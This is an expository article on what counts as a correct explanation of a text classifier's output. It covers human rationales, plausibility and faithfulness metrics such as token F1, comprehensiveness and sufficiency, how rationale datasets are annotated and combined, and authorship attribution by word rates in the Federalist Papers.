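# Ground-truth explanations for text classification, and downstream performance as a substitute for them

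## What a correct explanation of a text classification would be

Text classification assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter classifies emails as spam or not spam, and a moderation system might classify posts as hate speech or not. Developers build most of these systems by training a model on labeled texts, then use the model to label texts that nobody has read. The trained model, or classifier, usually returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

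An explanation of a classification identifies which features of the text led to the label. Large classifiers compute labels using millions of numerical weights and don't produce a readable explanation, so a separate procedure has to produce one, and that procedure can be wrong. Labels can be checked against the correct labels in a test set, but few datasets include correct explanations, and it is not obvious what those should contain.

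### The forms an explanation takes

A rationale is the part of a text, or the written reason, that someone gives to justify a label. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sorts rationales by size (single words, snippets of several words, sentences, paragraphs) and by whether they come from the text itself. An extractive rationale consists of words or passages marked in the text, such as "in this book" in a review labelled "about a book". A free-text rationale is a comment in the explainer's own words.

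Free-text explanations can give reasons that cannot be expressed by highlighting words in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets, gives the example of a dog that runs on a track in one sentence and around its yard in another. The label is "contradiction", and the written reason is that people do not usually have a race track in their yard, a fact that appears in neither sentence. The review also mentions comments that contain no personal attack, where the label "no attack" is justified by the absence of abuse, which an annotator cannot highlight.

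Extractive rationales also differ in how they weight the words. People mostly give yes/no marks, while software mostly gives graded scores. An attribution method scores each word of an input by its importance to a classifier's output. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) represents the human rationale for a text of *p* tokens (words or pieces of words) as a list of *p* zeros and ones, and the attribution method's output as a list of *p* real numbers.

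*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME makes many copies of the text, deletes random words from each, and records the probability that the classifier assigns to the label for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these probabilities, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the word scores. A word's score is positive if the word raised the label's probability and negative if it lowered it.

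To compare graded scores with yes/no marks, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, for instance by keeping the top *k* words. The cut-off discards information. If "okay" scores 0.4 and "fine" scores 0.6, as in an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, a threshold between them treats "okay" as having no importance.

An exhaustive rationale marks all the evidence for the label, but many human rationales mark only enough to justify it.

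### Three things called "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the data that people treat as holding the true values. *Position* (2026), a paper on the term, argues against using it in the singular, because every ground truth results from a series of decisions, and different decisions produce different ground truths for the same task. The problem is worse for explanations, because "ground truth" then covers answers to three separate questions.

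- **The reasons people give.** Why should this text have this label, according to someone who reads it?
- **The features that separate the classes in the data.** Which words or patterns really do occur with one label and not with the other?
- **The features that a given classifier used.** What in this text moved this model to its output?

The words a classifier relies on can be very different from the words a person would cite as evidence for the same label, as an example in the LIME paper shows. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

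A reader asked to justify the label would presumably have marked a passage about God or belief, and would never have marked "Posting", even though that word separates the classes in that collection. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) finds the same pattern in the collection's test set, where "Posting" occurs in almost 20% of the posts but only twice in a Christian one, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. The word would presumably be useless in posts from anywhere else, so which features separate the classes depends on the data.

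The features that predict the label in the data can also differ from the features the classifier uses. When Ribeiro and colleagues considered the same posts without headers, the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted a lot. "Posting" still separates the classes in the original collection, but a classifier trained without headers cannot have used it. The same mismatch happens with artificial data, where the researcher writes the rule that produces the labels and so knows which features matter. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes a case in which the importance scores known from the data generator did not match the boundary the trained model had learned.

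Which of these is the correct explanation depends on what the person asking wants to know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts an applicant, who wants to know why a model made its prediction about them, with a biologist, who uses a model to find out how genes work. The applicant needs to know which features the model used, even if they make little sense, while the biologist has little interest in the model's quirks. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make the same distinction and choose the kind of explanation the applicant needs. They take the true explanation to be the features that influence the prediction, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

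### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's quality can mean its plausibility or its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with human reasons or convinces people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier relied on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing the two, after finding that many researchers conflated them or didn't say which one they were measuring.

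An explanation can have either quality without the other. If LIME's account of the newsgroup classifier is correct, "Posting" is a faithful explanation but an absurd one. Conversely, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that attaches similar ones to a classifier's outputs. These will sound right but need not reflect how the classifier works. They consider convincing but unfaithful explanations possibly the worst kind when the stakes are legal, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and believes that the reasons given are the ones the model used.

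Plausibility also has no single definition. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. Other researchers measure it as overlap with a gold rationale, which is a human rationale treated as the correct answer. A person may well find an explanation convincing even if they would have marked different words.

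Researchers disagree more about how to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg reject asking people to judge it, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also reject human gold labels, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, nevertheless instructs raters to score both plausibility and faithfulness from 1 to 5, though they see only the text, the highlighted words and the predicted label. The faithfulness score therefore seems to record only a second impression of plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

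### Measuring overlap with a human rationale

The usual measures of plausibility count the words marked by both a person and an attribution method. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the sentence "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie" to show why the position of a word matters. Suppose this is a film review labelled "negative", and a person marks "not a great movie", while an attribution method, after a cut-off, marks "not", "movie" and both uses of "great".

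| | I | had | great | expectations | but | this | was | not | a | great | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Precision is the share of the method's words that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's words that the method found. Token F1 combines them:

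F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both marked "not", the second "great" and "movie". Precision is therefore 3/4, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.75. Intersection-over-union divides the words that both marked by the words that either marked:

IoU = words marked by both / words marked by either = 3/5 = 0.6

The two errors differ in kind, but these numbers don't show it. Leaving out "a" is harmless. Marking the first "great" suggests a misreading, because that word describes the writer's expectations and doesn't criticize the film, yet it lowers the method's score no more than leaving out "a" does. A measure that ignored position would not count it as an error at all, because "great" is on the person's list.

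DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, proposed another score based on intersection-over-union. It counts a predicted passage as a match if its intersection-over-union with a human passage is more than 0.5, and then computes F1 over the matches. The score is meant to be lenient, so that one extra word does not spoil a good answer. In the film review, the result depends on what counts as a passage. If the method's marked words are treated as one rationale, they score 0.6 and match. If they are treated as three separate runs of words, the best run, "great movie", scores exactly 0.5 against "not a great movie", so nothing matches and the F1 is zero. For graded scores, DeYoung and colleagues vary the threshold across its whole range instead of choosing one cut-off, and report the area under the precision-recall curve.

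The choice of metric also depends on how complete each rationale is. If the person marked only enough to justify the label and the method marked everything relevant, precision will be low even though the method made no mistake, and Herrewijnen and colleagues advise looking at recall instead. If the human rationale is exhaustive and the method picks only its top three sentences, the advice is to look at precision.

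### Measuring reliance by taking words away

The common measures of faithfulness need no human marks. They alter the text and watch the classifier. Write *p*(text) for the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label. DeYoung and colleagues define:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text with the rationale removed)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(rationale alone)

Removing the method's four-word rationale from the film review leaves "I had expectations, but this was a", and keeping only the rationale leaves "great not great movie". The classifier might give "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full sentence, 0.55 with the rationale removed and 0.85 on the rationale alone (invented figures). Comprehensiveness would then be 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency would be 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

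High comprehensiveness is good because it means the classifier's confidence fell when the words were removed. A negative value means the classifier became more confident without the words that supposedly explained its prediction. For sufficiency, a low value is better, since it means the words alone nearly restored the classifier's confidence. This confuses people often enough that Resck and colleagues multiply sufficiency by −1, so that higher is better for both measures. Readers comparing published tables therefore have to check which version of sufficiency each one uses.

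Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that one can read a rationale as a claim that the prediction depends on the marked words, or as a claim that those words are enough to support it. The comprehensiveness formula tests the first claim and the sufficiency formula tests the second, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. When a word is repeated, the second claim can hold without the first. If a favourable review contains "great" twice and the rationale marks it once, deleting the marked one may change nothing, because the classifier still has the other. Wiegreffe and Marasović still regard the single mark as a perfectly valid justification.

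The phrase "great not great movie" is also ungrammatical. A classifier trained on whole reviews had nothing like it in its training data, so some of the change in probability may come from the strangeness of the input. Researchers also remove words in different ways. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) replaces the words outside the rationale with asterisks, while others delete them.

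DeYoung and colleagues used a random ranking of the words as a baseline. They tested a classifier built on the 2018 language model BERT on film reviews, and averaged the two measures over several rationale lengths. The random ranking scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency, and LIME did better on both, at 0.187 and 0.093. Attention weights, which set how much each word counts when the network combines them, were less faithful than LIME as measured by comprehensiveness (0.129). They were more plausible, however, agreeing much better with the human marks (0.417 against 0.280 on the precision-recall measure).

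### Usefulness as a substitute

When there is no gold rationale, researchers often use a downstream-task proxy, which measures an explanation's quality by how much it improves performance on some task. Three such proxies are common. Training gain is the increase in a model's accuracy on true labels when explanations are added to its training. Simulation accuracy is how often a person or another model correctly predicts the classifier's output, whether or not that output is right. Human decision accuracy is how often people choose the true label when shown the explanation.

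The word "Posting" would do well on some of these and badly on others. Anyone who knew about it could predict the newsgroup classifier's output on many posts, and could even label posts from the same collection correctly without reading them. Knowing about it would not help them with posts from anywhere else.

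## How human rationales have been collected, and the case for them

The most direct way to get a reference explanation is to ask the person who labels a text why they chose that label. Researchers have done this for text classification since at least 2007, but they have asked annotators to mark quite different things, and these differences affect every score that later studies compute from the marks.

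### What human reasons offer

Anyone who can read a text can check a human rationale for it. If an annotator labels a film review "negative" and marks "not a great movie", a second reader can agree or object without access to any model. But nobody can tell by looking at attribution scores whether they match the classifier's computation. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that some projects have also used rationales to clean their data, by dropping labels whose rationales looked abnormal or by showing one annotator's rationale to another as an argument to answer.

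Asking for a reason also seems to improve the label. Kutlu and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge the relevance of web pages, and according to Herrewijnen and colleagues, the workers made fewer mistakes when they had to give a rationale. Workers who must give a reason have to think about the decision, and they can't cheat as easily by picking the same answer every time. Judging relevance takes some thought, however, and the benefit may be smaller for texts whose label is obvious.

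Human rationales can also reveal when a classifier relies on accidental cues. A developer who compared the words people marked with the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" would have noticed the mismatch. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, argue that benchmarks that score only accuracy reward this kind of shortcut. They propose adding human rationales to the standard benchmarks, so that systems must recover the reasons as well as the labels.

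A mismatch between the attribution and the human rationale doesn't show what went wrong, because the classifier may be using an accidental cue, the attribution method may have misrepresented the classifier, or the annotator may have marked only part of the evidence. A match is also inconclusive, because overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and Schlegel and colleagues point out that two passages can share words and differ in meaning.

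### What annotators have marked

Utrecht University keeps a public list of rationale datasets, with the wording of the instructions for many of them. These nine show the range.

| Texts | Annotators | What they marked or wrote | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2007) | The researchers | Important words and phrases | 1,800 reviews |
| Aviation safety reports (2011) | One researcher, one student | Enough phrases to convince | 1,233 reports |
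| Sentences from film reviews (2013) | Crowd workers | The sentiment of every phrase | 215,154 phrases |
| Wikipedia comments (2018) | 40 students | Personal attacks | 1,089 comments |
| Web pages (2020) | Crowd workers | Two or three copied sentences, and written reasons | Over 10,000 |
| Yelp reviews (2020) | Crowd workers, three per review | All words that indicate the sentiment | 5,000 reviews |
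| Comments on newspaper articles (2021) | Crowd workers | The *k* most important words | 775 comments |
| Indian Supreme Court cases (2021) | Five legal experts | Sentences that explain the judgment | 56 cases |
| Twitter and Gab posts (2021) | 253 crowd workers, three per post | Words and phrases behind a "hate speech" or "offensive" label | 20,148 posts |

The film reviews come from Zaidan and colleagues (2007), who introduced the practice. For a positive review, they asked the annotator to highlight "the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie". They did not ask for all the evidence. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that the highlights cover about 11% of a review, or 82 of 774 words on average.

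Abedin and colleagues (2011), who worked on the causes of aviation incidents, stated the same policy explicitly. Annotators had to mark enough for "convincing support" but did not have to "go out of their way to mark everything". Sen and colleagues (2020) instead told annotators of Yelp reviews to highlight "(ALL) the words that are indicative of the chosen sentiment". In the sentence "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie", an annotator following the first policy could mark only "not a great movie", while one following the second might well add "had great expectations, but", since the disappointment also suggests a negative review.

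Jayaram and Allaway (2021) instead set a range for the number of words to select from each comment. Their crowd workers decided whether a reader's comment was for or against a topic, then selected its *k* most important words, where *k* had to fall within that range. Workers were told that a word was important if masking it would make the stance harder to judge. This is a removal test like comprehensiveness, except that the annotator imagines the effect of the removal on a human reader. A fixed range makes the rationales similar in length and so easier to compare, but workers have to add or leave out words when the evidence falls outside the range.

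For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Socher and colleagues (2013) had crowd workers rate the sentiment of every phrase in a sentence's grammatical tree, from single words up to the whole sentence. They did not ask for rationales, but later researchers derived them from the ratings. Carton and colleagues work down from the top of the tree and keep a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of anything inside it. For example, if workers rated a sentence +1, the phrase "truly wonderful" within it +2, and "wonderful" alone +1, the method would reject the whole sentence because it contains a stronger phrase, and would keep "truly wonderful". The method picks up every strongly worded phrase, so the rationales are exhaustive by construction, but no person said that those phrases were the reason for the label.

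Experts are much scarcer than crowd workers. Malik and colleagues (2021) had five legal experts predict the judgment in 56 of the Indian court cases and then mark the sentences that explained it. Chalkidis and colleagues (2021) had one expert mark the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases from a European dataset on alleged human rights violations. Most of the dataset's roughly 11,000 cases have only automatically derived "silver" rationales. Experts given the same task can also mark text differently. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, Malik and colleagues could sort their five experts into those who reasoned "holistically" and those who marked the bare minimum.

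### Written reasons, second opinions and machine drafts

Some projects ask annotators to write their reasons instead of highlighting text. For the Social Bias Frames dataset, Sap and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers state in simple phrases what social media posts implied about groups of people, and collected 34,000 of these implications. Highlighting would miss many of them, because a post's offensive content is often implied rather than stated. However, written reasons are harder to score, because two people can give the same reason in entirely different words.

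Other projects involve a second person. Kutlu and colleagues asked workers to say why they agreed or disagreed with "Tom's decision", where Tom apparently stood for an earlier annotator. Ramírez and colleagues (2019) had new workers rate the usefulness of existing rationales, which turns yes/no marks into graded ones. But when five people rated a model's highlights for forty posts in *Disagreeing Rationales*, their agreement was low. One post joked that girls in the Boy Scouts could bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model highlighted words including "real" and "women", and the raters' plausibility scores ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5.

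With eye-tracking, annotators would not have to mark the text. A researcher records where they look while they choose a label and turns this into a heat map of the text. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention eye-tracking only as a possibility, citing Eberle and colleagues (2022). However, a hate speech dataset with gaze data, Gaze4Hate, appeared in 2024. People also look at words because they are long or unfamiliar, so a heat map is weaker evidence of an annotator's reasons than a deliberate mark.

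A language model can also draft explanations for people to check. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, use explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for two collections of memes, one in English labelled for hate and the other in Arabic for propaganda. Human annotators gave the explanations an average of about 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, clarity, plausibility and informativeness. Memes combine text with an image, so the result may not carry over to plain text.

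The raters also had an easier job than annotators who write reasons from scratch. They judged whether a fluent reason was acceptable, so their ratings don't show whether they would have given that reason themselves. High agreement between raters is also less impressive than it looks. For a further set of machine-written reasoning steps, Kmainasi and colleagues compute agreement as one minus the variance of the ratings divided by the largest variance possible on the scale. If one rater gave every item a 4 and another gave every item a 5, their agreement would be about 0.9 even though they never chose the same number.

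Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that annotators edit draft explanations rather than only judge them. They point to VQA-E, a dataset of questions about images with explanations converted automatically from image captions. These explanations were notably less plausible than those crowd workers wrote under careful supervision for a similar dataset.

Herrewijnen and colleagues report that, in several studies of sentiment and topic classification, asking annotators for highlights at most doubled the time per text, and that the extra time shrank as annotators gained experience. They tentatively conclude that people form a reason while they choose the label, and then need time only to mark it. Schlegel and colleagues rely on the same idea when they argue that rationales add little to an annotator's mental effort. Still, if the time per text doubles, a project with a fixed budget might get only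 half as many labelled texts. Written reasons probably take longer than highlights, and nobody has established whether the "at most double" figure holds for harder tasks.

### How many datasets there are

Only about ten of the 65 datasets in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review assign a label to a single text, judging by the tasks it lists. These cover film and product reviews, personal attacks, hate speech, social bias, writing style, phishing emails and alleged human rights violations. The rest concern answering questions, checking claims against a source, judging whether one sentence follows from another, or describing images. The total counts a few datasets twice because they contain both highlights and written reasons. All but one of the 65 are in English.

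More recent lists that concentrate on text classification are slightly longer. *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024) lists 17 datasets published up to 2023. Some entries give the size of the original text collection, such as 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, and probably not all of those texts have rationales. Utrecht University lists 29 datasets, none later than 2022. One concerns lung scans, and about a third involve sentiment.

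Utrecht University lists "gold rationales", a standard for judging explanations, as a purpose for only nine of the 29 datasets. Many of the others, including the film reviews, were meant to help train better models, which may require only a few strong phrases per text. Later researchers used the same marks as gold rationales, where completeness matters much more.

Mendez Guzman and colleagues found that most studies also gave no details about their annotators, such as age, gender or ethnicity. They credit Jakobsen and colleagues (2023) with the first sentiment dataset to include both rationales and annotators' demographics. Data for subjective classes is still scarce. *Disagreeing Rationales* used only two datasets because so few collections have word-level marks from several people for each text.

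### How instructions and workers change the marks

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, by Chiang and Lee and by Sullivan and colleagues, which found that the instructions given to annotators greatly affect the form of their rationales and how exhaustive they are. A low overlap score can therefore mean that the model's rationale and the annotator's were produced under different standards for how much text to mark.

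Researchers who reuse a dataset often don't know which policy the annotators followed, and Wiegreffe and Marasović found that experts had made different guesses. DeYoung and colleagues treated the rationales in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as exhaustive, while Carton and colleagues expected them to be incomplete. Both groups assumed that the rationales were exhaustive in E-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. But E-SNLI annotators had instructions to highlight words in only one of the sentences when the label was "neutral". Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore ask researchers to publish the instructions word for word, or at least a screenshot of what annotators saw.

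Who writes the explanations also matters. In CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with written explanations, "rivers flow trough valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different questions, misspelling included. Wiegreffe and Marasović think one worker probably wrote them all. E-SNLI had more safeguards, but its workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, and a model trained on explanations from so few people can learn their habits instead of the task. E-SNLI also used 56 templates to filter out uninformative explanations, but most of those that remained still followed 28 patterns.

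Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that projects should teach workers the task, test them on it, and cap the share of the data that any one person produces. They also warn against asking people to explain a label that someone else chose. A worker who doubts the label can only guess why it might be right, so the same person should choose the label and explain it, or at least confirm that they agree with it. The warning applies to some extent to Mohseni and colleagues (2021), who gave each worker the sentiment of a film review and asked for the words that explained it.

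### Combining annotators who disagree

Careful instructions don't make people mark the same words. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Disagreeing Rationales* compares two datasets on this measure. HateXplain, listed in the table above, contains 20,148 Twitter and Gab posts, each with three annotators. HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, each marked by two experts.

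| | Agreement on labels (α) | Agreement on rationales (α) |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The HateXplain annotators agreed slightly more about which words supported the label than about the label itself. Two people can pick out the same slur and still disagree over whether it makes the post hateful or merely offensive.

Researchers have to combine several annotators' marks to get one gold rationale. A majority rationale keeps the words that most annotators marked, and a union keeps every word that anyone marked. A graded rationale scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it. One HateXplain post, an attack on supporters of immigration, shows how much the gold rationale can depend on the method.

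| Word | Annotator 1 (hate speech) | Annotator 2 (offensive) | Annotator 3 (hate speech) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | ✓ | | ✓ | 2/3 |
| immigration | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1 |
| islamic | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1 |
| culture | | ✓ | | 1/3 |
| refugees | | ✓ | | 1/3 |
| idiot | | ✓ | | 1/3 |
| liberal | ✓ | ✓ | | 2/3 |
| progressives | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1 |
| globalists | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1 |

For this post, the majority rationale has six words and the union has nine. In the study, one model was trained on majority rationales and another on graded ones. Here the first highlighted exactly those six words and the second exactly those nine. Scored against the majority rationale, the first model gets a token F1 of 1.0 and the second gets 0.8. Against the union, the scores swap, so the choice of reference determines which model scores higher.

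The annotator who chose the other label marked all three words that the majority vote drops. One of them, "idiot", is a fair reason to call the post offensive but a poor reason to call it hate speech. Dropping it therefore removes a reason for a different label rather than a careless mark.

The same study measured the effect over whole datasets with SRA, a method that trains a classifier's attention weights to match human marks. The researchers trained it on several versions of the same annotations, including one made of randomly sampled words. For the graded version, they used two loss functions, which penalise mismatches between the weights and the marks in different ways. The scores below are passage-level F1, based on intersection-over-union, and word-level F1.

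| Rationale used in training | HateXplain, passages | HateXplain, words | HateBRXplain, passages | HateBRXplain, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.716 | 0.745 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.321 | 0.556 |
| Random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.373 | 0.535 |
| Graded, soft loss | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.105 | 0.322 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.429 | 0.655 |

On HateBRXplain, the passage score ranges from 0.105 to 0.716 for the same kind of model on the same comments. The researchers conclude that graded and other "softer" rationales generally do better, but these figures only partly support that. Majority rationales are clearly best on HateBRXplain. On HateXplain, random words get the top passage score, which is hard to treat as evidence that they make good rationales. Each model was also trained with a single random seed, so gaps of a few hundredths may be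 due to chance.

"Majority" is also an odd term when there are only two annotators, because there is no majority if one marks a word and the other doesn't. A cut-off of one half must either include all such words, which gives the union, or exclude them all. The union and majority scores for HateBRXplain are far apart, so the researchers seem to have excluded these words, and the "majority" rationale would be the set of words that both experts marked.

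The case for keeping the disagreement is stronger if it reflects stable differences between people. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested this on sentence pairs for which the same four annotators had each given a label and a written explanation. They converted each response into a vector, subtracted the part that came from the sentences, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57% of the time from one response, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when they averaged 50 responses by the same person.

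Random slips would have averaged out, so the annotators differ in consistent ways. But some of those differences are stylistic. One annotator wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used the first person more. The vectors also included the label, and the annotators favoured different labels. Chen and colleagues therefore show that annotators are recognizable, but not that each has a settled view of what counts as a reason.

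People can also give the same label for different reasons. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five people judge whether a statement followed from a caption, and later whether it followed from the photograph that the caption described. The researchers then compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs the person kept both the label and the reason, and in 157 they kept the label but gave a different reason. A dataset that recorded only labels would have missed these 157 changes, although new reasons were to be expected because the evidence had changed.

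### How human rationales do when words are removed

The most serious objection to using human rationales as a reference comes from Carton and colleagues. They scored the human rationales from six datasets, three of them for single-text classification, on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as if an attribution method had produced them. If human rationales correctly identified what a classifier should use, an accurate classifier's confidence should drop when the marked text is removed and hold when only that text is kept.

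Human rationales often scored poorly on the standard measures of faithfulness. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models tested, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, they were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for at least one much simpler and less accurate model. A method that imitated human rationales perfectly would therefore get mediocre scores on these measures.

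Part of this comes from the measures. Some classifiers favour one class before they read anything, and a rationale for that class looks sufficient however little it contains. The classifier for personal attacks predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale for the comment "makes sense. have a good one" scored 0.971 for sufficiency (here with higher as better) and 0 for comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the effect of deleting the whole text. In the notation used earlier, their corrected scores are:

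*N* = *p*(full text) − *p*(empty text)

normalized sufficiency = 1 − [*p*(full text) − *p*(rationale alone)] / *N*

normalized comprehensiveness = [*p*(full text) − *p*(text with the rationale removed)] / *N*

They limit both to the range from 0 to 1. In the film review example, the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.55 without the rationale. If it gives 0.40 on an empty text, *N* is 0.50, normalized sufficiency is 0.90 and normalized comprehensiveness is 0.70. After the correction, the marks for "no attack" comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

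The correction doesn't explain why comprehensiveness stays low for the single-text tasks, so Carton and colleagues drew what they call fidelity curves. They removed a random 5% of the words from each human rationale, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and recalculated both scores at every step. Each removed word goes back into the rest of the text, so the two scores can fall at different rates.

| What the rationale is like | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
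|---|---|---|
| Brief, every word counts | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant, several words each suffice | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Padded with irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Dependent, words work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

Suppose an annotator marked "dull", "boring" and "a waste of time" in a review. If "dull" is left out of the rationale, the other two still support "negative", so sufficiency hardly changes. But "dull" is now in the rest of the text, where one such word may be enough for the classifier to recover the label, and comprehensiveness falls sharply. If the rationale is instead "not" and "great", losing either word sharply reduces sufficiency, but comprehensiveness hardly changes because the lost word is little evidence of the label on its own.

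All three single-text datasets (the film reviews, the sentiment treebank and the personal attacks) showed the redundant pattern. The tasks that compare two texts depended more on combinations of words. Redundancy explains much of the low comprehensiveness. In one Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one, though the instructions asked for all of them. That rationale scored 1.0 for sufficiency and 0.001 for comprehensiveness.

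The usual reply is that human rationales are meant to explain why a text deserves its label, not to describe a model. Annotators usually write them before the classifier exists. Wiegreffe and Marasović hold that a valid highlight must be sufficient but need not be exhaustive. They think researchers ask for exhaustive marks because these make faithfulness easier to measure. They add that two of the worst results concern labels that highlighting cannot justify, "no attack" and E-SNLI's "neutral".

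Carton and colleagues' own results partly support the reply. When they scored the same marks repeatedly while RoBERTa was training, its accuracy settled after one pass through the data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the marks kept fluctuating. The marks and texts stayed the same, so only changes in the model can have caused this. A low score is therefore a good reason not to treat human marks as a record of what a classifier used, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they are good reasons for the label.

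The reply works better for comprehensiveness than for sufficiency. If the marked words don't support the label even for a human reader, the annotator has made a mistake, regardless of what any model does. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the annotator didn't mark the album's title. In an example from E-SNLI, the annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other, the words that make the sentences contradict each other, but the model had not learned that they conflict. The sufficiency scores were 0.005 and 0.002, and a person has to read both texts to see that the annotator was at fault in the first case and the model in the second.

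## Why people cannot supply reasons for some classes

A careful reader can spot an album title that an annotator forgot to mark, but careful reading doesn't help with some classes. Herrewijnen and colleagues want labelling projects to collect rationales by default, but they admit that this is difficult for tasks that people do badly, and that researchers use computers for some tasks because people do them badly. Their example is authorship attribution, or deciding who wrote a text. Authors differ slightly in how often they use short sequences of letters and function words (words such as "of", "by" and "upon" that hold sentences together). A reader who can't tell two authors apart can't mark the words that distinguish them.

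People may be unable to give reasons for a class because the evidence is the absence of a word, the sum of many small differences, or a rate, which no single passage shows. They may also have confident but wrong beliefs about the classes.

### When the evidence is a rate

Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published the Federalist Papers anonymously in 1787 and 1788, to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Most of the 77 newspaper essays have an agreed author, but twelve were disputed between Hamilton and Madison. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the question by counting words. The two men wrote in much the same style. In an earlier count, Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

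An essay's topic is misleading evidence of who wrote it, though a reader looking for reasons would probably start there. Hamilton never used the word "war" in 23 of the 48 papers that Mosteller and Wallace counted, but used it more than 14 times per 1,000 words in another. Because the rate depends on the topic, Mosteller and Wallace considered such words dangerous as evidence of authorship. They preferred function words, which writers use at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject.

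The best single word they found was "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. In a paper of 2,000 words, we should therefore expect it about 6 times from Hamilton and about a third of a time from Madison. Mosteller and Wallace found that the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, fitted Hamilton's use of "upon" fairly well. If the expected count is λ, the probability of seeing the word exactly *x* times is:

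P(*x*) = e^(−λ) λ^x / *x*!

Setting λ to 6 for Hamilton and to 1/3 for Madison gives the following probabilities for a 2,000-word paper.

| Times "upon" occurs | Probability if Hamilton wrote it | Probability if Madison wrote it | The count favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.717 | Madison, 289 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.239 | Madison, 16 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.040 | Neither |
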